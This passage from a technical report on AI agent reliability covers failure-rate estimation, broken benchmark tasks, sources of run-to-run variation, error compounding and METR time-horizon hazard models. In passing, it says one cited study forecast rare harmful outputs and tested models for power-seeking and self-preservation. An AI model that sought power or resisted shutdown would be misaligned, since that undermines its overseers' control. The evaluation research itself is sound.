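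That bound is cautious because it ignores what the repeats reveal about how tasks differ. The beta-binomial model uses that information. It assumes that the failure probabilities of different tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The mean is a/(a + b). A small a + b means that most tasks are near 0 or 1, as with agent A, and a large a + b means that they are all much alike, as with agent B. The tester picks the a and b that best fit the failure counts of all her tasks. After f failures in N runs of a task, the estimate of its failure probability is then

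(a + f) / (a + b + N).

For example, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the average failure rate is 10%, but most failures come from a few tasks. About 69% of tasks would have no failures in 20 runs, compared with 12% if every task had a 10% failure rate. For a task with no failures in 20 runs, the model's estimated failure probability is 0.5%, with a 95% upper bound of about 3%, well below the 14% in the table. If a + b were very large, the same result would be treated as luck and the estimate would stay near 10%.

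The lower bound is reliable only if the assumed curve is accurate. Twenty runs can't distinguish a task that never fails from one that fails once in a thousand runs, so the data barely constrain the curve close to zero. If every task carried the same small risk of, say, a wrongly deleted record, the fitted curve would probably not reflect it, even though a company with enough customers would notice the failures.

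### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Companies often care about events that they don't expect to see in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such events from small samples. They studied single answers from a language model, not agents. For each query, they measured the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has some small probability p of producing that behaviour.

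The more queries there are, the higher the failure probability of the riskiest one. Jones and colleagues found a regular pattern in this increase. If pₙ is the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds, then −ln pₙ shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.01% probability of failure and the riskiest of 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −ln pₙ has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives 0.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, 2% for 100,000 and 5% for a million. In practice, the method fits a straight line to the ten riskiest test queries on a transformed scale and extends it. This is justified by extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the worst flood in a century.

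The forecasts were useful but rough. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the failure probability of the riskiest query among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over all the settings they tried, they came that close 72% of the time, and the forecast was too low in 34% of cases. A company will usually care more about the chance that at least one answer goes wrong when the model answers every query once, and forecasts of that chance from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the worst ten, was off by a factor of more than 300 on average.

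Several of the method's assumptions could fail in practice. The test queries need to resemble later ones, but attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it. The method also relies on ten data points that may not yet show how the extreme cases behave. The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries, because checking a forecast at real scale would take millions to billions of queries. Jones and colleagues also tested for power-seeking and self-preservation, but they used multiple-choice questions and accept that a model's answers may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

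The method is also harder to apply to agents because measuring p takes many runs. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate p in a single computation from the probabilities that the model assigns to words. An agent's outcome depends on what its tools return, so a tester can measure p only by running the task repeatedly. When Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on ordinary answers, they needed at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in all. With 20 runs per task, the smallest rate above zero that a tester can observe is 5%, which is far too coarse to reveal the trend that the method extends.

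### Faulty tasks and a false floor of failure

More runs make a measured failure rate more precise, but they can't correct for broken tasks. If the answer key is wrong or the task is impossible, even a perfect agent fails every time. This matters more as agents improve. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and an agent fails 2% of its runs on the rest. Its measured failure rate is 6.9%, and nearly three quarters of those failures come from the broken tasks. An agent that failed only 1% of its runs on the sound tasks would still have a measured rate of about 6%, so halving the real failure rate lowers the measured one by less than a percentage point.

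The best-known case is τ-bench. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found the 24 faulty airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues dropped. Some had wrong answers in the answer key, and others had ambiguous instructions. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set, some tasks also referred to past dates, so the requested action was impossible.

Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set of tasks with results on the cleaned one. Every agent was more accurate on the clean tasks, and almost all scored better on safety and predictability. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success, improved the most. The researchers had expected this, because an agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

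Older figures for GPT-4o suggest why consistency didn't. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) gives GPT-4o's scores on the airline tasks before and after faulty ones were removed. The last column below uses the formula that links outcome consistency to pass@1 and pass^2.

| Airline tasks included | pass@1 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 20% | 0.55 |
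| Without wrong answer keys | 55% | 29% | 0.53 |
| Also without faulty user instructions | 60% | 32% | 0.51 |

An agent fails an impossible task every time, so removing the task raises the success rate but takes a perfect 1 out of the consistency average. Faulty tasks therefore make agents look less able than they are, and sometimes more consistent. The table also limits how much failure we can blame on the benchmark, because GPT-4o still failed 40% of its runs on the cleanest set and had only about a one in three chance of passing a task five times in a row.

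Deciding which tasks are faulty takes judgement. The pass^5 figures in the table fit a final set of 31 tasks, which would mean that this study dropped 19 tasks, whereas Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24. GPT-4o seems to have passed about one in seven runs on those 19, so some faulty tasks can still be passed.

The tester's own set-up can also cause failures. In *Veritas* (2026), Terminal-Bench 4.0's reference solutions failed their own tests on 22 of 66 tasks, and another 11 tasks gave no usable result. The researchers blamed their environment and excluded all 33. They must have been right about many of these tasks, because Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47 of the 66 in the leaderboard runs that the Trust Layer researchers used, including at least 14 of the 33. Without the check on the reference solutions, an agent tested in the Veritas environment would have shown a high failure rate that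 had little to do with the agent.

Grading scripts can also record failures as passes. When the Trust Layer researchers reran the scripts on saved outputs from Agents' Last Exam, 36 of 102 recorded passes became failures, and 8 of 216 recorded failures became passes. On Terminal-Bench, 16 of 172 passes became failures and no failures became passes. Some of these reversals may be errors in the regrading rather than the original grading, but they suggest that correcting a benchmark may not always raise an agent's score.

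The easiest protection against faulty tasks is to check them before anyone runs an agent on them. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark with emotional customers, reviewers read all 580 new tasks and found 101 that needed correction, even though software had already replayed the reference solutions. Afterwards, a person using the same kind of tools as the agents attempted a selection of the tasks that every model had failed in every run, and completed them, which showed that the agents were responsible for the failures on those tasks.

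## Why the same agent on the same task takes different paths

An agent is a computer program, so two runs can end differently only if something differed along the way. The difference may be in the random numbers that pick the model's words, the rounding in its arithmetic, the replies from tools and customers, or the wording of the request.

### Drawing the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Software converts the scores into probabilities and uses a pseudo-random number generator to draw one token. The software adds that token to the text, and the model uses the longer text to score the options for the next token.

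The usual conversion gives a token with score z the probability

p = e^(z/T) / Σ e^(z′/T),

where the sum runs over the scores z′ of all tokens and T is the temperature. A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores, so the leading token wins more often. Suppose only three tokens have a realistic chance, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
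|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | practically zero |

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

Even a small chance of picking a different token at each step makes two long runs likely to diverge. If two runs that have matched so far pick the same next token 99% of the time, they have a 37% chance of still matching after 100 tokens and a 0.7% chance after 500.

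This kind of randomness is reproducible in principle. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that anyone who fixes the model, its input, the decoding settings, the numerical environment and the random number generator's state will get the same output every time. A company that rents a model over the internet controls only some of these.

Setting the temperature to zero to avoid this variation can make an agent worse. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests for each fix. They ran every task ten times at each model's recommended temperature and ten times at zero, for a total of 60,000 runs. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 did about equally well at its recommended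 temperature and at zero.

The results still varied at temperature zero. Qwen3-32B's scores in one scaffold ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The spread of scores did not shrink for any of the six combinations of model and scaffold, and it grew for some.

### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Computers store the numbers inside a model to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 each time, and the total is 1,000. If two processors each add half of the list, the first gets 1,000 and the second gets 8, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

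In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argue that the parallel design of graphics chips (GPUs) is not why a language model's output varies between identical runs, as many engineers had believed. They multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. A GPU runs thousands of calculations at once, and these may finish in an unpredictable order, but the calculations that a language model needs to produce text generally do not add numbers in the order they arrive.

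The number of requests that the server handles together, known as the batch size, varies with traffic. On a busy server, each processor core can do all the additions for one request. On a quiet one, some cores would then sit idle, so the software splits a single sum among several of them, like the two processors above. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores depending on how many other people are using the server. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one ranks first.

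Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The fix is to rewrite the three operations that add up long lists of numbers (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new versions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new versions are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the fix, after some optimisation. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, accepted the explanation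 and built on the fix (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Someone who runs an open model can remove this source of variation themselves, but a customer of a commercial model has to rely on the provider to do it.

### From one token to a wrong refund

Differences in wording matter more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent's text determines what it does next. It hardly matters whether a chatbot says Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" or "New York City".

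Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a jacket and gives the order number, but has since bought a similar jacket. In the first run, the agent writes "I will look up the" and the next token is "order". It calls the tool that fetches that order, finds one jacket and refunds it. In the second run, the agent instead picks "customer", which has almost the same score. It calls the tool that lists all the customer's purchases, sees two jackets, assumes she means the recent one and refunds that. The grader passes the first run and fails the second.

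After "customer", the second run can go wrong without any further randomness. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop in which software turns the model's text into an action, the action returns an observation, and the observation becomes part of the model's next input. From the first lookup onwards, the model in the second run works from different information than in the first.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs of their coding agents token by token and found that the runs often diverged within the first few percent of the trajectory and went on to different solutions. An early divergence doesn't prove that a later failure began there, because two runs may first differ in a harmless choice of words, and many pairs that diverge early both succeed.

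### Web pages, tools and simulated customers

Even a perfectly repeatable model will behave differently if its environment responds differently. Web pages change, databases get updated and servers time out, and as Hydari and Iqbal note, fixing the random numbers prevents none of this. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web agents, reports that a plain agent can beat a more elaborate one in one run and lose to it in another, partly because the two encountered the website in different states. Agents that call the model more often also have more chances to encounter a bad state.

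Rabanser and colleagues tested tool errors directly by injecting faults such as timeouts and refused connections into 20% of calls. Most agents kept nearly all of their accuracy, but the test is milder than the 20% rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software tries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, before it passes any error to the agent. All three attempts fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent sees an error in about 2% of its calls.

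Simulated customers also phrase their replies differently from run to run, and their weaknesses can turn a small difference in the agent's behaviour into a different result. Yao and colleagues describe a simulated customer in τ-bench who accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking its features. With a customer like that, the outcome depends on which lamp the agent happens to suggest, whereas a more careful customer would have caught a bad suggestion.

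It is unclear how well simulated customers imitate real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares human and simulated customers on 165 τ-bench tasks and reports that they behave differently. An agent's results could vary more or less with real customers than they do on the benchmark.

### Wording and unclear instructions

People rarely ask for the same thing in the same words. To measure the effect, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most frontier agents lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer by searching the web, reading files and running code.

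The researchers' explanation is that a customer-service agent has only a few sensible sequences of tool calls to choose from, so a slight misreading has little effect. On the open web, the same misreading may lead an agent to start a different search and never return to the right one. This explanation is plausible, but some of the loss may have occurred because the new versions changed the meaning of some questions. The checks that the researchers describe cover formatting and length, not meaning.

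Unclear instructions can also make results vary between runs. If a request has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that picks a reading anew each run will sometimes pass and sometimes fail, while an agent that always picks the wrong reading will fail every time.

### Separating the causes on a desktop computer

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to find out how much three causes contribute to inconsistent results: randomness during the run, ambiguous instructions, and plans that change from run to run. They tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks in browsers, office programs and the operating system. For each cause, they changed the set-up to reduce it, ran every task three times and compared the results with those of the original set-up.

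To remove the model's own randomness, they set the temperature to zero and used the batch-invariant arithmetic described above. This was possible only with models they could run themselves, so they tested three fairly small open ones.

| Model | pass@1, usual settings | pass^3, usual settings | pass@1, deterministic | pass^3, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 29.3% | 16.6% |
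| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% | 15.2% | 29.0% | 20.5% |

Two of the models became more reliable and Qwen became less so. The gap between pass@1 and pass^3 is more informative. A deterministic model that receives the same screens each time must produce three identical runs, so pass^3 must equal pass@1. Instead, pass^3 was 8 to 13 points lower, compared with 10 to 11 points under the usual settings. Unless the arithmetic was not fully deterministic, something outside the model must have differed, perhaps how far a window had loaded when the agent took its screenshot. On these desktops, such differences were enough to cause nearly as much inconsistency as all the sources together.

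The researchers also had each model write a plan once and follow it in every run. With the fixed plan, Qwen returned to about where it started, OpenCUA changed little, and UI-TARS lost most of its earlier gain.

To study ambiguity, they switched to stronger models and rewrote the instructions to state what the grader would check. In two other versions, the agent kept the original instructions but could retry up to five times after a failure. In one, it learned only that it had failed, while in the other a simulated user also explained what was wrong. The table gives pass^3 for each version.

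| Model | Original | Clearer instructions | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 58% | 56% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36% | 38% | 50% | 63% |

These are the largest gains in the study, but a company is unlikely to match them. The clearer instructions came from the grader's own script, and the simulated user had access to the evaluation. A real user may not know in advance exactly what result she wants, and a failed run may go unnoticed.

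Much of the gain also came from agents succeeding more often overall rather than more consistently. With clearer instructions, GPT-5's pass@1 rose by 10.5 points and its pass^3 by 12.2, so the gap between them narrowed by only 1.7 points. The gap narrowed from 9.0 to 5.8 points for Claude and widened slightly for Kimi. The original instructions seem to have caused many failures that happened on every run, as well as some that happened only on some runs.

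To test planning, the researchers started from the clearer instructions and let each agent attempt a task several times. They used the true results to summarise what had worked and what hadn't, then gave the agent a plan based on that summary for its next runs. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen from 58% to 65% and Kimi's from 38% to 42%. Claude's fell from 67% to 63% in the first round and recovered to 66% in the second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude often solved tasks by writing code, and that the effects of that code were hard to detect with the software used to review the runs.

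They conclude that variation in strategy is a key cause of unreliability, but the evidence for this seems weaker than for the other causes. A plan built from earlier attempts includes information about what works on that task, which would help even an agent that never changed its strategy. The earlier experiment used fixed plans without this information, so it is a better test of variation alone, and those plans did little to improve reliability.

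### Does the number of steps explain the difference?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found inconsistent outcomes in all the agents they tested, including those they ran at temperature zero. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found almost no variation at that temperature. It used 150 cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model reads a request and a list of functions and writes the calls that would satisfy the request. The grader compares these calls with the expected ones without executing them. Over ten reruns, the grader's verdict changed on one case for Llama 3.1 8B, three for Llama 3.3 70B and four for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

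The researchers also made trivial changes to the prompt. They removed extra spaces, put labels around the request, or added a sentence telling the model to use the tools provided. Average accuracy hardly changed, but different cases passed. The researchers report that the variation from these changes was 11 to 58 times larger than from reruns.

That ratio compares the standard deviation of changes in the overall score, for reruns, with the standard deviation of changes in single cases, for wording. Averaging over 150 cases alone shrinks a standard deviation by a factor of about 12. The paper's appendix also gives case-level figures for reruns, with a warning that they are not comparable with the score-level ones. Squaring a case-level figure gives roughly the share of cases on which two runs disagree, which allows a fair comparison.

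| Model | Two reruns disagree | Two wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% of cases | 2.7% of cases |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Wording still matters more for two of the three models, although the rerun figure for the smallest model comes from a single case. There is no difference for the third, Llama 3.3 70B.

The low rerun rates do hold up, and they are far below those of agents that work over many steps. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested web-development agents at temperature zero, with and without a simulated user who steps in only after a failed first attempt. The first attempts in the two conditions were therefore plain repeats, yet 11.5% of tasks changed verdict with one model and 12.7% with another. The coding agents of Bjarnason and colleagues seem to have been at least as variable. At temperature zero, the standard deviation of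 their scores over 500 tasks was between 1.0 and 1.8 points, which implies that two runs of a task disagreed somewhere between 10% and 32% of the time. (Ten repeats give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the true range may be narrower.)

The number of steps could account for a gap of this size. Those coding agents made an average of about 31 tool calls per run. For the two larger models in the audit, reruns disagreed about 1% of the time. If each tool call had a 1% chance of changing the final verdict, 31 calls would change it 27% of the time.

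The most direct evidence on steps is mixed. GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels, which need one or two steps, three to five, or at least six. If steps were all that mattered, outcome consistency should fall from each level to the next. Rabanser and colleagues found that it fell for some models and rose for others. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because agents fail the harder tasks more often, and an agent that fails every time scores as perfectly consistent.

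The experiments also differ in other ways. A single function call is short, and the Feynman answers were identical for their first 102 tokens, so many calls may end before a difference can appear. The Princeton agents dealt with live web pages or simulated customers, and those built on reasoning models ran at their default settings, so ordinary sampling probably contributed to the variation too. But the SWE-bench agents had no simulated customers and ran at temperature zero, and their results still varied, so neither simulated customers nor sampling can fully explain the differences between runs.

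A clean test would keep the model, the server and the tools' replies fixed and change only the number of steps. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) comes close. Its ten simulated tools always return the same output for the same input, and each task allows up to ten rounds of calls. But it uses a temperature of 1.0, to match how companies deploy agents, so it can't isolate the variation that remains at a temperature of zero.

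The longer chain of steps is probably the main reason for the difference, because rounding, timing and tool replies can change the run's path at each step. Chen, Qian and colleagues advise testers to spend their budget on different wordings or more cases instead of further reruns. That is reasonable for single calls at temperature zero, but they warn against extending their results to agents that work over many steps. A tester who skipped reruns of such an agent would miss much of the variation.

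## How small errors build up over a long task

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step goes right with probability q, and the agent can never repair a mistake. The agent succeeds only if every step goes right, so its chance of success is qⁿ. With q = 0.99, its chance of success is 90% for a task of 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500.

When errors are rare, qⁿ is close to e^(−n(1−q)), so the chance of success depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors, n(1 − q). Halving the error rate per step therefore roughly doubles the length of task an agent can finish at a given success rate. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the success rate from 90% to 95% on a 10-step task, and from 37% to 61% on a 100-step task.

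### Mistakes the agent can repair

Real agents repair some of their mistakes. A coding agent may see a test fail and correct its code, and a customer-service agent that opens the wrong order can close it and open the right one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes agents' growing ability to finish longer tasks mainly to their being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

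If the agent repairs nine errors in ten before the next step, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and its chance of success over n steps is 0.999ⁿ. This chance still falls exponentially, as before, but ten times more slowly.

Recovery can also change the shape of the curve. Suppose a mistake takes the agent off course, and at every later step it has a chance of getting back. If e is the chance per step of going off course and c is the chance per step of returning, the probability of being on course after n steps is

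c/(c + e) + e/(c + e) · (1 − c − e)ⁿ.

As the task gets longer, the second term shrinks towards zero and the success rate levels off at c/(c + e). The table compares the three cases with an error rate of 1% per step. The last column also assumes a 9% chance per step of returning.

| Steps | No recovery | Nine errors in ten repaired at once | Agent can return at any later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 93% |
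| 100 | 37% | 90% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 90% |

The last column overstates success rates for most real work, because an agent can't take back an email or restore a database that has no backup. With even a small chance of such an error at each step, the success rate falls toward zero as the task gets longer. Errors can also make further errors more likely. An agent that writes the wrong order number in its notes may use it in every later step, and its success rate will then fall faster than qⁿ.

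### A half-life for agents

To see which of these curves real agents follow, we need results for tasks of very different lengths. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, has the best-known set. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and then fits a single curve of success against task length, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

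Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. He borrowed the idea of a hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment for something that has not failed yet. If an agent has the same hazard λ in every minute of human working time, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is

S(t) = e^(−λt).

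This is the same formula, qⁿ, except that n now counts minutes instead of steps and q is the chance of getting through each minute without failing. The agent's chance of success therefore falls exponentially with the length of the task, in the same way that radioactive atoms decay. Its half-life is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

The model makes a prediction that anyone can check. Setting S(t) equal to a success rate p and solving for t gives a horizon of −ln(p)/λ. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then

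ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.223 / 0.693 = 0.32.

The hazard λ cancels out, so the ratio should be the same for every agent. By the same formula, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes or less.

When Ord wrote, the best model on METR's tasks was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered that ratio of 0.25 close enough, given the noise in the data, to the 0.32 that a constant failure rate predicts. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, an agent that can do a day's work half the time would get two days' work right 25% of the time.

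### Why Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit

Claude Opus 4.5 was much further from the constant-hazard prediction. Using its older task suite, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

One possible reason is that the hazard falls as a task goes on, for instance because an agent that has understood the problem and set up its files has passed the riskiest part. Gus Hamilton tested this idea by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve,

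S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k sets the direction of the hazard. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is less than 1 and rises if k is more than 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant hazard in February 2026.

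Under a Weibull curve, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.32^(1/k). A k of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15, and a ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a k of about 0.48. Ord therefore expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low k, but Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other agents. Ord found this puzzling and suggested there might be too little data on any one model.

The other possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but 30% of tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and 70% are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. The overall success rate is

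S(t) = 0.3 × 2^(−t/20) + 0.7 × 2^(−t/600).

The agent's success rate falls to 80% for tasks of about 26 minutes and to 50% for tasks of 4 hours 51 minutes. These horizons are nearly the same as those of Opus 4.5, even though the hazard never changes within a task. As tasks get longer, the agent soon fails nearly all the hard ones, and its overall success rate then falls only as fast as its success rate on the easy ones. Ord had warned in a footnote to his original paper that a mix of tasks could make the hazard appear to fall.

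Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a horizon curve alone can't settle the matter. METR fits the curve

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. Setting S to 0.8 gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the ratio of the two horizons is 4^(−1/β). Zhao proves that whenever this ratio is a quarter or less, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly the same curve. So does some mixture of tasks whose hazards rise. The ratio of 0.09 for Opus 4.5 is thus compatible with a hazard that falls, stays the same or rises within each task, and Hamilton's estimates do not show that it falls.

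### A horizon is not a repeat rate

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) formally defines the horizon by the success rate averaged over all tasks of a given length. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours therefore averages 50% across two-hour tasks, but doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance on each one. It might complete half of them every time and never complete the others, like agent A, or it might have an even chance on every one, like agent B but with a lower success rate.

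METR's repeated runs show that agents are closer to the first pattern. If tasks of the same length were equally hard for an agent and its runs were independent, Nguyen and Fithian would expect about 60% of the sets of repeated runs to either all pass or all fail. The actual figure was 83%. A company that wants to know whether an agent can reliably do a particular two-hour job should therefore run that job several times rather than look up the agent's horizon.

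Human time is an especially poor guide to difficulty for some task lengths. Across METR's 228 current tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI systems. Where success rates barely vary with task length, a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls in this range, although it comes from the older suite, so it is probably less certain than a figure in minutes suggests.

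Horizons for higher success rates are even less certain. METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. He concludes that nobody knows how long a task can be before agents fall below 99% reliability, although much useful work requires at least that level.

Testing newer models will not resolve this unless the tasks are harder. When METR announced its current suite in January 2026, it acknowledged that the suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). As of October 2026, the most recent model on METR's plot was Claude Mythos, added in May (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

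### Using repeated runs to test the hazard

Repeated runs can also help show whether the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task of the same kind succeeds. If the hazard rises, the long run is less likely to succeed than both short runs, because its second hour is riskier than its first. If the hazard falls, the long run is more likely to succeed.

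Zhao applied this test to METR's data by asking how much longer a task must be for one run to be as unlikely to succeed as two runs in a row of the original task. If the hazard were constant, the task would have to be twice as long. For the median frontier model, it had to be only about 1.3 times as long in METR's older data and 1.4 times as long in the newer data, which points to a rising hazard. Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that the ordinary 50% horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the horizon for passing four runs out of four. With a constant hazard, it would be four times as long.

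However, the evidence for a rising hazard is fragile. Zhao compared only runs from different batches, in case runs that METR had launched together resembled each other. The result then held for all five frontier models in the older data and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer data. In another version of the test, Zhao used all the runs but limited the newer tasks to those that METR had timed people doing, leaving out those whose length it had only estimated. The result then held for none of ten frontier models. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in any version of the test.

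The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for another hour. Long tasks might instead be harder from the start, which would produce the same results. Zhao accepts that METR's data can't separate these explanations, and proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths. Until someone does this, varied difficulty seems the safer explanation for Opus 4.5's low ratio, because the unanimous runs are direct evidence of it.

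### Drifting away from the usual path

Horizon data record only whether a run succeeded. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looked at what happens during a run, using records from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Notion and Kubernetes. The tasks take about 20 rounds of tool calls on average. Each of 22 models attempted each task three times, which gave 2,286 complete sets of three runs. Every run failed in 1,485 sets, every run passed in 286, and the results were mixed in the other 515 (22.5%).

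Lee compared the successful and failed runs within each mixed set. All runs in a set use the same model and task, so neither a weaker model nor a harder task can explain the difference in outcome.

To measure how far a run strayed, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs of each task. The list excluded runs by the scored model's own family, so a model could not score well just by resembling itself. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with the list, divided by the number of different tools that appear in the run or the list. If the list contains a data fetcher, a file writer and a command to declare the task finished, a run that uses all three and also opens a web page scores 3/4.

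Successful runs scored about 0.64 on average and failed runs about 0.59. The gap of 0.06 was small but too consistent to be chance, and it remained after Lee adjusted for the length of the runs. In about 40% of the mixed sets, the successful runs were no closer to the usual tools than the failed ones. Lee estimates that a score 0.06 higher goes with a success rate about 5 percentage points higher.

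Lee argues that runs drift gradually rather than going wrong at one early step. A tenth of the way through, successful and failed runs had the same scores. The gap between them was 0.01 to 0.02 from a quarter to three quarters of the way through, and reached 0.04 by the end in the runs long enough to analyse. Agents also tended to use unusual tools in succession. After a usual tool, the next one was unusual about 18% of the time, and that chance was about 23 points higher after an unusual tool. Even then, the agent was more likely than not to return to a usual tool at the next call.

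These results do not rule out early mistakes, because the score is based only on the name of the tool in each call. An agent that refunds the wrong jacket may use the same tools as one that refunds the right jacket, and would then get a perfect score. Lee's own example also looks more like a sudden wrong turn than a gradual drift. Two runs of the model GLM-4.6 made the same choices for five steps. One then wrote the required file and finished at the sixth step, while the other switched to a different tool for reading web pages, made 32 more unusual calls and never wrote the file.

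Lee describes the link between drift and failure as causal. This assumes that the randomness in a run's path is unrelated to whether the run would have succeeded anyway. Even if that is true, the randomness changes many things at once. For example, misreading a file may lead an agent both to fail and to try unusual tools, in which case the misreading causes the failure and the tools don't. Failure could also lower the score directly, since an agent that gives up early never uses the tools for the final steps. That would help explain why most of the gap appears in the last quarter of the run. Lee concedes that the study can't rule out a hidden cause of this kind and that only an experiment could.

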